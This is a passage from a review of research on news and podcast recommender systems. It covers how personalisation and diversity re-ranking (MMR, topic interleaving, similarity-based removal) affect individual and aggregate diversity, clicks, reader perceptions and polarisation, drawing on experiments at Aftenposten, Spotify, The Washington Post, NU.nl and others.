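|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |
| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
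| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Gini index across sections, articles seen | 0.650 | 0.615 | −5.4% |
| Gini index across sections, clicks | 0.552 | 0.542 | −1.8% |
| Different articles seen per day, whole group | 142 | 245 | +73% |
| Different articles clicked per day, whole group | 128 | 229 | +79% |
| Share of the day's articles clicked by someone | 90.2% | 93.8% | +4.0% |

Click-through rate rose mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles, not because they clicked on more. Exposure became somewhat more even across sections, while clicks became only slightly more even. The clearest change was in the number of different articles that readers as a group saw each day, which was 142 under the old ranking and 245 with personalisation.

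These figures leave out the articles that editors placed and any article that nobody clicked during the test. Leaving out unclicked articles raises the coverage figures. If the personalised ranking also showed more articles that nobody clicked, its advantage in coverage would be smaller. The CTR figures also look odd. These subscribers apparently saw only about 20 articles in a month and clicked on more than half of them, whereas readers at Ekstra Bladet clicked on about 4% of personalised recommendations. Holzleitner and colleagues say that counting unclicked articles would lower the CTR only slightly. The logs may have captured only part of what people scrolled past, in which case the exposure figures are less reliable than the click figures.

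Some sections became less prominent even though the spread across sections was more even. Oslo news fell from third to eighth place among the sections people saw most, and politics dropped out of the top ten, while the newspaper's magazine and debate section moved up. An editor who wants subscribers to follow city politics might not consider this an improvement, even though it is one as measured by the Gini index.

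Holzleitner and colleagues calculated the Gini index for each group's combined views and clicks, not for each reader. This is the larger problem for anyone worried about filter bubbles, because a group's index doesn't measure how varied each person's reading was.

| | Unpersonalised | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A's clicks | 3 world news, 1 culture | 4 world news |
| Reader B's clicks | 3 world news, 1 culture | 4 culture |
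| Combined clicks | 6 world news, 2 culture | 4 world news, 4 culture |
| Gini index of combined clicks | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effective number of topics per reader, from HHI | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Personalisation can spread readers' combined clicks perfectly evenly across topics even while each reader ends up with a single topic. The published Aftenposten results are consistent with this, but also with each subscriber reading more broadly.

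### Podcasts on Spotify, measured both ways

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues measured both individual and aggregate diversity in a podcast experiment. The test ran for two weeks in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. Everyone saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

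Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation raised the number of podcasts played per user by 29%. Among users who played any, individuals in the personalised group listened to a less varied mix of categories, with 11.5% lower entropy. But they differed more from one another, with a 6% increase in a measure of how far each listener's mix was from the group's average mix.

The individual result reverses when the calculation includes people who played no podcasts. Entropy then rises by 21%, because Holtz and colleagues gave these people an entropy of zero and personalisation led more people to try a podcast. Comparing only listeners can also mislead, since people who listened only because of personalisation may differ from those who would have listened anyway. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either version. Entropy in this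 group fell by an estimated 11.3%, almost the same as in the simple comparison of listeners.

Two features of the measure could exaggerate the fall. People who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts in the personalised group, and fewer plays tend to mean lower entropy. Creators can also give one podcast several category labels, so a person who plays only podcasts with a single label gets a lower score than someone whose podcasts have several. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the labels.

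Spotify fixed the recommendations before the test began and removed the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so the experiment also didn't test a feedback loop. Any narrowing came from the initial suggestions and what people did after them. Among people who played podcasts from other parts of the app, where nothing had changed, the entropy of those plays was about 3% lower in the personalised group. The effects shrank quickly once the test ended, which suggests that two weeks of narrower suggestions didn't narrow most people's habits for long.

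### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | German homepage | Aftenposten | Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Editors' choice | Popularity, freshness and CTR | Most popular among similar people |
| Algorithm | Matches categories, adds current trends | Collaborative filtering, 20% of the score | Neural network using music history |
| What it controlled | One article | Most of a feed | A shelf of ten podcasts |
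| What was randomised | Visits | Readers | Groups of users |
| Variety within one person's choices | Lower | Not reported | Lower |
| Variety across the audience | Not reported | Higher | Higher |

The results in the last two rows are compatible because they concern different measures: individual diversity fell, while aggregate diversity rose. Both effects appeared at Ekstra Bladet, where personalised lists were less varied than the popularity list but spread the audience over more of the pool. Personalisation may also have had both effects at the German site and at Aftenposten, with each study reporting a different one.

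The two newspapers could check this with data they already have. Aftenposten's logs contain about 12 clicks per subscriber, enough to calculate an average HHI across tens of thousands of readers after correcting for the number of clicks. The German outlet could pool all clicks from personalised visits and compare their spread with that of clicks from edited visits. If individual Aftenposten readers also turned out to read more broadly, there would have to be another explanation.

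The results may differ partly because the experiments compared personalisation with different baselines. Almost any departure from a shared popularity ranking will spread readers across more articles. Aftenposten's personalised version also cut the weight of popularity from 50% to 40%, which alone could have let less popular articles rise. To separate this effect from that of personalisation, the newspaper would need a third group whose extra 20% came from a random score. When the baseline is an edited page, the editor may already be varying the subjects on purpose, which leaves personalisation less room to add variety and more room to reduce it.

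The German data offer a partial test of this, because the algorithm gave new readers whatever category was popular. For these readers, the experiment compared editors with something close to a popularity ranking, and Claussen and colleagues found little difference in HHI. But new readers also had the fewest clicks, so the HHI would not show a difference even if there were one.

The type of algorithm may also matter. A system that matches categories recommends more of what people have already read, while collaborative filtering can suggest a section they have never opened. Claussen and colleagues favour this explanation. They cite an experiment at an online retailer in which Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that collaborative filtering made individual customers' purchases more varied and total sales more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues cite the same experiment and describe its result as the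 opposite of their own. They suggest that the setting and the measure both contributed to the difference, since the retail study counted products and theirs counted categories. Each newspaper ran only one personalised algorithm, so neither dataset can show how a different algorithm would have affected the same readers.

The amount of personalisation differed too. The German slot had room for one article, which always came from the reader's top category. A feed has room for second and third interests, and at Aftenposten the personal score could only adjust a ranking largely determined by other factors. Holzleitner and colleagues plan to test a larger weight. A less even spread of clicks across sections as the weight rose from 20% to, say, 60% would suggest that personalisation broadens reading when it is mild but narrows it when it is strong. Nobody has reported such a test on a newspaper's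 front page.

Each reader in Aftenposten's experiment stayed in the same group throughout, so the data could also show whether the difference between the groups' section Gini scores grew or shrank over the 34 days. Holzleitner and colleagues publish these scores only for the whole period, but weekly scores would be simple to add.

### Aggregators against newspapers

The measured difference in diversity for news aggregators also depends on what they are compared with. Huellmann and Sensmeier (2022), in *No Filter Bubbles?*, used automated browsers to collect articles with personalised and unpersonalised profiles, and estimated that personalisation changed news diversity by 8–12%. They found a difference of less than 5% between the personalised aggregators and newspaper websites arranged by editors, and concluded that filter bubbles caused by low news diversity are unlikely.

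Both findings can be true even if the whole 8–12% was a loss. An aggregator draws on many publishers, so it can lose some variety and still offer about as much as one newspaper. The comparison with newspapers is relevant to someone choosing between an aggregator and a newspaper, and the comparison between profiles is relevant to someone deciding whether to switch personalisation off. Because the readers were test profiles, the experiment measures what aggregators show, not what people would click.

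### AI answers in a newspaper's search

In an experiment between 1 October and 7 November 2024, The Washington Post added AI-written answers to its site search for some readers. Each answer summarised articles from the archive, cited up to five of them and appeared above the usual results. The experiment tested search rather than a recommender, because readers typed in what they wanted to know. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers, 10,922 of whom got the answers.

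The researchers used software to describe each article as a mix of 58 topics, then used entropy to calculate each reader's effective number of topics. The average rose from 4.58 to 5.55 when they counted both the answers displayed and the articles opened. It rose only to 4.61 when they counted opened articles alone, a change well within the range of chance. The answers showed readers a wider range of topics, but the articles each reader opened were no more varied.

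How much the answers added depends on how they are counted. Lee and colleagues gave an answer the average topic mix of the articles it cited. An answer based on three articles about different subjects therefore counts as spread over all three, which a single article rarely is. Each answer also counted as much as an article, although it was roughly a tenth as long. They tested several alternatives:

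| What counts as consumption | Change in effective number of topics |
|---|---|
| Opened articles only | +0.03 |
| Articles and answers, main analysis | +0.97 |
| Each answer counts as half an article | +0.61 |
| Topic software run again with a different random start | +0.32 |
| Answer topics estimated from the answer's own text | +4.22 |

Every version that includes the answers shows a rise that chance is unlikely to explain. But the size of the rise varies more than tenfold, and just rerunning the topic software cut it by two thirds, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the figure of 0.97.

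The answers also changed which readers entered the calculation, because it excluded anyone with fewer than two items, counting both articles and answers. As a result, 61% of readers who got answers qualified, compared with 30% of the others, and these two groups may differ in their interests. Lee and colleagues partly addressed the difference in the number of items by drawing two at random for each reader, and the gap stayed at 0.96. That check removes the effect of seeing more items but not the difference in who qualified.

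Across the audience, opened articles did become a little more varied. Their effective number of topics rose from 44.4 to 45.3, and the share going to the ten most popular topics fell from 41% to 38%. Readers also had more in common, because the amount of information they received on the most widely read topics rose by 69%, almost entirely through the answers. Measured by articles alone, the reach of these topics fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1% of people. A reader can get a wider range of news and have more of it in common with other readers, but here both depended on people reading the answers, and the logs don't record whether they did.

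The random assignment is also open to doubt, because the newspaper ran the experiment and didn't disclose its assignment code or the intended split. The share of readers who got answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. In their main tests, Lee and colleagues compared readers who arrived on the same day, and adjusting for the earlier differences barely changed the estimates, so a faulty assignment is unlikely to account for the results.

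## Adding diversity to a ranking and its effect on clicks

A publisher can make a personalised ranking more varied, usually by re-ranking, which means reordering or replacing items in a finished list of recommendations to meet a further goal. The recommender still scores articles one at a time, and a second step then chooses among them by comparing them with one another. Most tests on stored logs suggest that re-ranking for variety lowers accuracy, but clicks have fallen in some live tests and risen in others.

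### Three ways to re-rank a list

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) is the classic method for adding diversity to a ranking. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced it for search engines and automatic summaries in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. In *Summarization*, Goldstein and Carbonell give the example of a reporter who searches a newswire archive for airline disasters. The first result is about the crash of TWA flight 800, and so are the next thirty or so. All match the search, but most repeat what the reporter has just read.

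MMR builds a new list one article at a time, starting with the most relevant. It then scores every remaining candidate:

$$\text{score}=\lambda\times\text{relevance}-(1-\lambda)\times\text{highest similarity to any article already chosen}$$

MMR adds the candidate with the highest score to the list, then recalculates the scores for the next place. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, MMR reproduces the original ranking, and at 0, relevance has no effect after the first pick.

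Suppose football article A is already on the list, and there are two candidates for second place.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football B | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.355 | 0.52 |
| Politics C | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

At a relevance weight of 0.7, the politics article (C) takes second place, and at 0.8 the second football article (B) does. The switch comes at about 0.74. If C takes second place at 0.7, B can still come third, because its score stays at 0.355, while another politics article with a relevance of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.7 to C would score only 0.175. In that case, MMR moves B down by only one place.

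The formula uses an article's highest similarity to any chosen article, not its average similarity, so a near-copy of one chosen article gets the full penalty even if it differs from the rest. This avoids the weakness of intra-list distance (ILD), which can reward a list made of two clusters of duplicates.

A value of λ that works on one site may not work on another, because its effect depends on the scale of the relevance scores. If the recommender gave click probabilities of 0.085 and 0.06 instead of 0.85 and 0.60, the politics article would rank higher at any λ below about 0.97.

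Goldstein and Carbonell tried MMR on a search for Reuters articles about Brazil's foreign debt. The ordinary ranking's top 20 included two copies of the same story, in eighth and ninth place. With λ at 0.7, MMR moved one copy up to sixth and the other down to nineteenth. They asked five undergraduates to try both rankings without telling them how either worked. Four chose MMR for a final search task. The fifth preferred the ordinary ranking because it kept similar stories together, and another participant would have used MMR to find a topic and the ordinary ranking to read more about it. Five people are too few to show which ranking is better, but their reasons suggest that the right amount of variety depends on what someone is trying to do.

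Topic interleaving is simpler. The software sorts articles into topics, ranks them by relevance within each topic, and takes the best remaining article from each in turn. Verachtert and colleagues give the example of a ranking with ten sport articles first, then three on politics, two more on sport and one on the economy. A six-article list would then be ordered sport, politics, economy, sport, politics, sport. The economy article moves from sixteenth place to third, even if the reader has little interest in it.

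The last method works by removal. It takes more articles than the list needs, adds up each article's similarity to all the others, and drops the one with the highest total. It then recalculates the totals and repeats until the list is the right length. Suppose the software must keep two of these four articles, ranked by relevance:

| Article | Total similarity to the other three | After dropping football A |
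|---|---|---|
| Football A | 1.6 | – |
| Football B | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Football C | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Politics D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The removal method removes football A first and football B second, leaving C and D, so it loses the two most relevant articles. This won't always happen, but it is a real risk in a system that ranks articles by similarity to what the reader has read, because the article closest to the centre of someone's interests is often similar to the other candidates too. MMR would have kept A. The removal method relies on its initial cut-off to protect relevance, since only articles near the top of the original ranking can get into the final list.

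### Why offline tests find a trade-off

Researchers usually test these methods on stored logs, where they nearly always find that diversity reduces accuracy. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Learnable Diversity-aware News Recommendation*, compared several methods on click logs from Microsoft News. They measured accuracy with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the articles a reader clicked are nearer the top of the ranking.

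| Method | nDCG, top ten | ILD, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| FIM, trained only to predict clicks | 0.422 | 0.178 |
| FIM, re-ranked with MMR | 0.406 | 0.206 |
| FIM, re-ranked with a determinantal point process | 0.408 | 0.203 |
| FIM, re-ranked by popularity within topics | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| LeaDivRec, trained for clicks and diversity together | 0.417 | 0.210 |

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) raised intra-list diversity by 15% and lowered nDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, by 4%. The determinantal point process, which favours sets of relevant but dissimilar items, had about the same effect. Re-ranking by popularity did much worse, lowering accuracy by 13% and raising diversity by only 4%.

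Some of this loss comes from the test itself. Suppose a reader clicked a football article that the original model ranks second, and MMR puts two politics articles above it. The clicked article is now fourth, so its contribution to nDCG falls from 0.63 to 0.43. On a live page with five visible slots, the reader might still have clicked it, and one of the politics articles as well. But articles that the old ranking never showed get no credit in any test on stored logs.

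A model trained to predict logged clicks learns to rank articles in the order that scores best when tested against logged clicks. If its predictions are good, almost any reordering, including one that adds diversity, will lower the score. Offline tests will therefore almost inevitably find that diversity lowers accuracy, and the size of the drop is a poor guide to how many clicks a publisher would lose.

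Offline scores can mislead even when diversity isn't involved. At Ekstra Bladet, Kruse and colleagues found that ZoRRO ranked logged clicks better than NRMS, but NRMS got the higher click-through rate on the live site. Such checks are fairly rare because, as Holzleitner and colleagues point out, most recommender research never reaches a live test.

### Training for both goals at once

Re-ranking can only work with the scores it receives, so some researchers build diversity into the recommender's training. LeaDivRec, the system Wu and colleagues propose, learns by minimising the sum of two quantities:

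$$L=L_{\text{clicks}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\hat y_i\,\hat y_j\,s_{ij}$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts clicks. In the second, $\hat y_i$ is the score the model gives article *i*, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of articles *i* and *j*. Two articles with a similarity of 0.9 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 add 0.65 to the sum. If the model lowers the second score to 0.3, they add only 0.24, so during training the model learns to push one of two similar articles down the ranking. A higher λ strengthens this penalty and increases diversity, the reverse of its effect in MMR.

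An ordinary recommender gives exact duplicates the same score because it scores each article separately. LeaDivRec processes all the candidates together. Several parts of its network each put the candidates in a random order and let an article's representation depend only on the articles before it. Two identical articles therefore have different representations and can receive different scores.

Wu and colleagues show the effect on one randomly chosen reader. NRMS ranked two reports about police footage of a kidnapped girl third and fourth. LeaDivRec kept the one the reader had clicked in fourth place and moved the other from third to twenty-first.

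In the main comparison, LeaDivRec's lists were slightly more diverse than the re-ranked lists, and its nDCG was only about 1% lower than FIM's. Even without the diversity penalty, processing the candidates together raised both accuracy and diversity compared with training methods under which each article was still scored separately. Part of the usual trade-off between accuracy and diversity therefore seems to come from scoring articles separately rather than from readers disliking variety. But all these results come from logs, and the methods could rank differently in a live test.

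Shi, Wang and Zhai (2022), in *DCAN*, add a different term to the training objective, which pushes the model's output away from a running total of what the reader has already read. On the larger version of the Microsoft News data, their system's lists were 13% more diverse than those of the most accurate model they compared it with, but its nDCG was 3% lower.

This is weaker evidence than the LeaDivRec comparison. The test used only each reader's last click, compared with 100 randomly sampled articles that the site may never have shown that reader. On the smaller dataset, MMR scored 0.477 on a measure for which random guessing gives 0.5, so the version of MMR tested was probably a weak baseline. A further table, meant to show which parts of the system matter, is inconsistent with the main results. Its accuracy figure for the full system is identical to the diversity score in the main results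 and far from the accuracy given there.

### An early live test at a Dutch newspaper

Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch business daily, was one of the first newspapers to publish a live test of this kind. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) first compared the top five recommendations for each of 115 readers with the five articles that editors highlighted on the front page. The recommendations spread over more sections, with an intra-list diversity (ILD) of 0.74 against 0.60 for the editors' selection, but fewer authors, because the recommender relied heavily on which authors a reader had read before.

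The test also showed the usual difference between individual and aggregate diversity. Over a day, one reader's top five recommendations covered 12% of the articles the newspaper published, compared with 30% for the editors' selection. Across all readers, the recommendations covered 77%.

Lu and colleagues then compared these readers' clicks in August, when the recommender was running, with their clicks in July. The August clicks covered a wider mix of sections, tags and authors, although the texts of the clicked articles were slightly more alike. They conclude that the recommender steered people towards more diverse reading. But the comparison had no group that kept reading the old site, so the change could equally have come from the August news.

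Their second study did have a control group. The newspaper's developers and journalists had agreed that recommendations should be fresh and sometimes surprising. Lu and colleagues chose freshness, and re-ranked articles by giving equal weight to the recommender's score and a score for how recently the newspaper had published each one. They did not target diversity because a diversity score, unlike a freshness score, depends on the other articles in the list, and computing it for every reader would have slowed the page.

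Between 25 November and 4 December 2019, 1,108 volunteers received either the ordinary or the fresher ranking, assigned at random. Diversity rose by 8% as a side effect, probably because some new articles displaced ones that matched the reader's history more closely. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the three places where the recommendations appeared. nDCG rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in one and fell in the other two, from 0.547 to 0.534 and from 0.498 to 0.474.

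Lu and colleagues describe this as a gain in freshness without loss of accuracy, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Their accuracy measure, nDCG, depends on where the clicked articles ranked, not on how many clicks there were. If readers clicked half as often but still favoured the top of the list, nDCG could stay the same. The test was also small enough that a modest loss could have gone undetected.

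The re-ranking itself faded during the test. The freshness formula counts the hours between the start of the study and an article's publication, then takes a logarithm:

$$\text{freshness}=1-\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\text{hours})}$$

With natural logarithms, an article published 48 hours into the test got 0.033 more than one published at 24 hours. By the tenth day, being a day newer added less than 0.003. The two groups may therefore have seen quite similar rankings for much of the test.

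The study is still useful as history because it showed that a newsroom could agree on a value other than clicks, turn it into a formula and run it on the live site. It is also another example of an offline test overstating live performance, since the recommender's nDCG was 0.71 on stored data and only about 0.5 in live use.

### The NU.nl experiment

The Dutch news site NU.nl later ran a larger test that measured clicks directly. Its editors worried that personalisation was narrowing the range of topics readers saw. The recommender chose new articles whose text was similar to what a reader had already read, and sport and general news dominated the results. Verachtert and colleagues first built topic interleaving in response, then developed the removal method when they saw interleaving's limits.

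For two weeks in January 2025, readers were randomly assigned to four equal groups and stayed in the same group throughout. One group got the ordinary personalised list, one got topic interleaving, and two got the removal method. The two removal versions differed only in their similarity measure. One used embeddings from BERT, a neural language model, and the other used TF-IDF word counts.

The lists appeared in three places: a block of five articles just below the editors' top stories, another block of five further down the homepage, and a page of 20 recommendations in the app. The removal method filled a block of five by starting with the ten most relevant articles and dropping five. Starting with more than twice the number needed took longer and rarely improved diversity. Removal added 50 to 75 milliseconds, so the delay that worried Lu and colleagues was no longer a serious obstacle,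 at least for this method.

| Ranking | ILS | Most common number of topics in the top five | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personalised list | 0.17 | 2 (40% of lists) | 11.61% |
| Topic interleaving | 0.16 | 5 (70%) | 10.74% |
| Removal, BERT embeddings | 0.11 | 3 (50%) | 11.91% |
| Removal, TF-IDF | 0.13 | 2 (40%) | 11.62% |

Removal with BERT embeddings made the lists more diverse and increased clicks by about three per 1,000 articles shown, a relative gain of 2.6%. Removal with TF-IDF also made the lists more diverse but left the click-through rate unchanged. Interleaving showed the most topics and reduced clicks by about nine per 1,000 articles shown.

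One explanation for the gain is that diversity reduces repetition. Suppose readers click a football report on 6% of visits when it appears alone, but on only 3% when a similar report sits above it, because someone who skips one will usually skip the other. A politics article with a 4% chance of a click is then the better choice for the second slot, although the recommender gives it a lower score. Verachtert and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that diversification moves up relevant articles that had been crowded out by articles similar to each other.

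The clicks fit this account. Football, the largest part of the sport section, lost the most space. In the BERT group, general news took up a smaller share of the recommendations than in the ordinary lists but received a larger share of the clicks.

Interleaving failed partly because of the site's categories. NU.nl had only six topics, including one for games and reader questions and another called "Other", so a list of five articles from five topics often included one irrelevant to the reader. The list could also be repetitive, since stories about the same celebrity could appear under general news, sport and culture. NU.nl had 25 narrower subtopics, but seven were in general news and only two in the economy. With these, someone who mostly read general news could have received a list made up almost entirely of it, which the editors ruled out.

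Verachtert and colleagues conclude that embeddings are a better basis for diversity than topic labels. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the methods also differed in how far down the ranking they could go for articles. Removal drew on the reader's ten best matches, while interleaving could use any article in a pool of 150 to 300. Interleaving topics within the top ten might have lost far fewer clicks. A fifth group with that ranking would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the cut-off.

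The cut-off also limits how much removal can help the readers the editors worried about most. If nine of someone's ten best matches are about football, at least four of the five articles in the final list will be too. The published averages don't show how much the narrowest lists changed.

### How far to trust the gain

A rise of 2.6% is small, so the details of the analysis matter. Verachtert and colleagues compared the groups hour by hour, because CTR varies more with the time of day than with the ranking. They found that the BERT version beat the other three by more than chance would explain. But they had randomised readers rather than hours, and the same readers kept returning, so a group that happened to contain slightly keener readers would have come out ahead in most of the 336 hours. This is unlikely to matter much with very large groups, but the paper doesn't give the number of readers.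 A second group with the ordinary ranking would have shown how much two groups with the same ranking can differ by chance.

The losses from interleaving are large enough to remain convincing despite this objection, although their exact size depends on the method. The overall averages imply a fall of 7.5%, and the hour-by-hour comparison gives 5.8%.

The experiment's CTR of 11 or 12% is also puzzling, because the site's usual daily traffic in the three places was about 4 million impressions and 193,000 clicks, or roughly 5%. Verachtert and colleagues probably counted or averaged differently in the experiment. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the CTRs themselves.

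The paper also can't show whether any individual's reading became more varied, because it breaks clicks down by topic only for each group as a whole. It doesn't report clicks on the rest of the site either, so the extra clicks may have replaced clicks on the editors' stories.

### Whether readers notice

In March 2025, Verachtert and colleagues surveyed users of the app's 20-article page. Everyone got the BERT version in the first week and the ordinary list in the second. After 20 seconds on the page, users saw a pop-up where they rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the list offered a rich variety and that it was relevant to them.

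| | Removal, BERT embeddings | Ordinary list |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 182 | 184 |
| Perceived relevance | 3.69 | 3.38 |
| Perceived variety | 3.48 | 3.67 |

Readers found the diversified list more relevant but not more varied. If anything, they found it less varied, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

The survey is much weaker evidence than the click test. It compared two weeks rather than two randomly assigned groups, so changes in the news or in who replied could have affected the scores. Only about 1.5% of people answered. Each respondent presumably saw only one version, and it is hard to judge a list's variety without another to compare it with.

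The gap between measured and perceived variety isn't surprising. *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations* tested whether intra-list similarity (ILS) matches human judgement. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach showed lists of seven films or recipes to 531 people who passed attention checks, and asked how diverse each list was. They built the lists to have low, medium or high ILS, calculated either from patterns in users' ratings or from descriptions of the items (genres for films, ingredients and instructions for recipes).

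| How similarity was measured | Low ILS | Medium ILS | High ILS | Did people see a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, from ratings | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Films, from genres | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | Not significant |
| Recipes, from ratings | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Recipes, from ingredients and instructions | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

The middle columns give the average perceived diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. ILS matched people's judgements in two of the four cases, and no single way of measuring similarity worked for both films and recipes. Participants named genre most often when explaining how they judged films, yet ILS calculated from genres didn't reliably match their ratings. But that study had only 55 participants, and the scores leaned in the expected direction, so a larger study might have found a difference.

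Even where ILS worked, people noticed only the most repetitive lists and rated lists with low and medium ILS almost the same. If news readers are similar, they will notice the removal of near-duplicates from a repetitive list, but not extra variety in a list that is already fairly varied. This could explain the NU.nl survey results, but the ILS values in the two studies come from different embeddings, so we can't compare them to tell whether NU.nl's ordinary lists were already varied.

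Jesse and colleagues describe a comparison by Starke and colleagues (2021), who found that computed similarity matched human judgement much less well for news than for films or recipes. For news, similarity computed from the full text of the articles matched best. Verachtert and colleagues cite research in which TF-IDF often agreed with readers' judgements of news, but they surveyed readers only about the BERT version. Readers might therefore have found the TF-IDF version more varied, even though it brought no extra clicks.

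They suggest that readers judge variety by obvious changes of subject. Two football articles may still seem alike even if they share little wording or meaning. If so, interleaving might have scored well on perceived variety while losing clicks, but the survey did not include interleaving.

ILS, clicks and perceived variety are separate outcomes. NU.nl improved ILS and clicks without improving perceived variety, so a publisher that wants readers to feel they are getting a broad range of news has to ask them whether they do.

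### When diversity costs clicks

The largest loss in a live test was on a service that recommends cultural activities rather than news. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) reports a ten-day experiment on about 400,000 of the service's users. One group got the existing recommendations. The other two got lists diversified with a determinantal point process. For one of these groups, the process took account of how well each activity suited the user, and for the other it treated all candidate activities as equally suitable.

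| Live test | How the method treated relevance | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| NU.nl, removal with BERT | Chose from the reader's best matches | +2.6% |
| NU.nl, removal with TF-IDF | Chose from the reader's best matches | About 0 |
| NU.nl, interleaving | Best match within each topic | −7.5% |
| Cultural activities, personalised scores | Weighed relevance against diversity | −37% |
| Cultural activities, equal scores | Ignored differences in relevance | −46% |

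The two services differ too much for an exact comparison, but within each the loss grew as relevance was given less weight. The cultural test also shows that trade-offs found offline can be real. The researchers expected relevance to fall, based on their offline results, and CTR did fall.

Diversity is most likely to gain clicks when the original list is repetitive and good alternatives rank just below it. The ideal case is a reader with several interests whose recommender serves only the strongest, because an article on the second interest can replace the fifth article on the first. Diversity loses clicks when the replacement is something the reader doesn't want, as happens with people who have one strong interest or with rules that give every category equal space. Between these extremes, a small change to the original ranking may add clicks by removing duplicates, and larger changes may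 lose them. In principle a site could find the turning point by testing several values of λ on live readers, but these experiments ran each method at only one strength.

### Why a short test can mislead

The randomised tests described here all lasted two weeks or less, and CTR over such a short period can overstate the value of diversity. A changed list may attract clicks out of curiosity that fade once people are used to it. CTR can also rise without any increase in total reading. At Aftenposten, CTR rose while total reading stayed nearly the same and readers scrolled past fewer articles.

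A short test can also understate the value of diversity. A reader may need to see several articles on an unfamiliar subject before clicking one, and the recommender then needs those clicks to learn which articles on that subject to choose. In the first two weeks, the site loses clicks while this learning happens and gets little of the benefit. Repetition may also bore readers slowly, and they would then visit less often but click just as much on each visit.

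CTR doesn't measure how often readers visit. If a more varied list lowered CTR by 3% but brought readers back 5% more often, and each visit showed the same number of articles, total clicks would rise by about 2%. Conversely, a 2.6% gain in CTR wouldn't increase total clicks if visits fell by 3%. The results from Lu and colleagues, Verachtert and colleagues and the cultural experiment don't include how often people returned, so they can't show which ranking leads to more reading over a year. To find out, a publisher would have to keep readers in their assigned groups for several months and count visits and total clicks per person, including people who stopped coming.

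## What narrower recommendations do to readers

A less diverse list isn't harmful in itself. Someone who uses one app for football and the radio for everything else loses little if the app drops its last politics article. Other sources also limit the effect on readers who rely on the app more heavily. Suppose the app supplies a fifth of someone's news and cuts politics from 30% to 20% of what it shows them. If politics makes up 30% of their news from other sources, it still makes up 28% of their news overall. The lost articles may also be ones the reader always scrolled past. And in the liberal model of democracy, people are free to choose a narrow feed as long as they still learn enough to vote.

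Critics allege three main harms, each with a different kind of narrowing behind it.

| Alleged harm | Narrowing that could cause it |
|---|---|
| Polarisation | Each reader sees fewer opinions |
| Ignorance of public affairs | Each reader sees less news about politics and government |
| Loss of common topics | Readers see different stories from one another |

A feed of only football news could leave a reader uninformed but is unlikely to make them hate another political party. A feed full of politics from one side could keep them informed and still make them hate the other party. Most live tests on news sites measured topic variety, so they provide little evidence about polarisation, the harm that researchers have studied most.

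### One sitting with like-minded news

Researchers distinguish two kinds of polarisation. Ideological polarisation is how far people's opinions on an issue are from the middle. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards others.

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, measured both in similar experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the US. They collected thousands of articles about migration from mainstream and partisan outlets and removed the outlets' names. To find out what appealed to people on the left, in the centre, on the right and with little interest in politics, they had other people rate the articles' teasers in a preliminary survey.

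The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three feeds. The like-minded feed offered articles that people with similar politics had rated highly. In the balanced feed, half of these suggestions came from people with different politics. Both feeds also considered the participant's earlier choices. The third feed was random. Participants saw six teasers, picked one article to read and then got six more. They read four or five articles in one sitting (the paper gives both numbers).

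Ludwig and colleagues measured ideological polarisation by asking participants how much they agreed with 12 statements about immigration and calculating how far the answers were from neutral. They measured affective polarisation by asking participants to rate parties from 0 to 100. The American score was the gap between the ratings of the two main parties, and the German score was the average gap between the ratings of a person's favourite party and each of the others in parliament.

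The analysis allowed each feed's effect to vary with how far a participant was from the political centre, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows each feed's effect relative to the random feed at both ends of that scale, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Feed and outcome | Country | Effect at the centre | Effect at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, ideological polarisation | Germany | +0.13 | −0.07 |
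| Like-minded, ideological polarisation | US | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Balanced, affective polarisation | Germany | −5.5 | +2.3 |
| Balanced, affective polarisation | US | −2.8 | +3.9 |

The like-minded feed made people at the political centre more polarised on immigration, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much participants' scores varied). The effect on the average participant was roughly half that. The like-minded feed had no clear effect on feelings towards parties in either country. The balanced feed reduced hostility among German moderates, but its effects in the United States could easily be due to chance.

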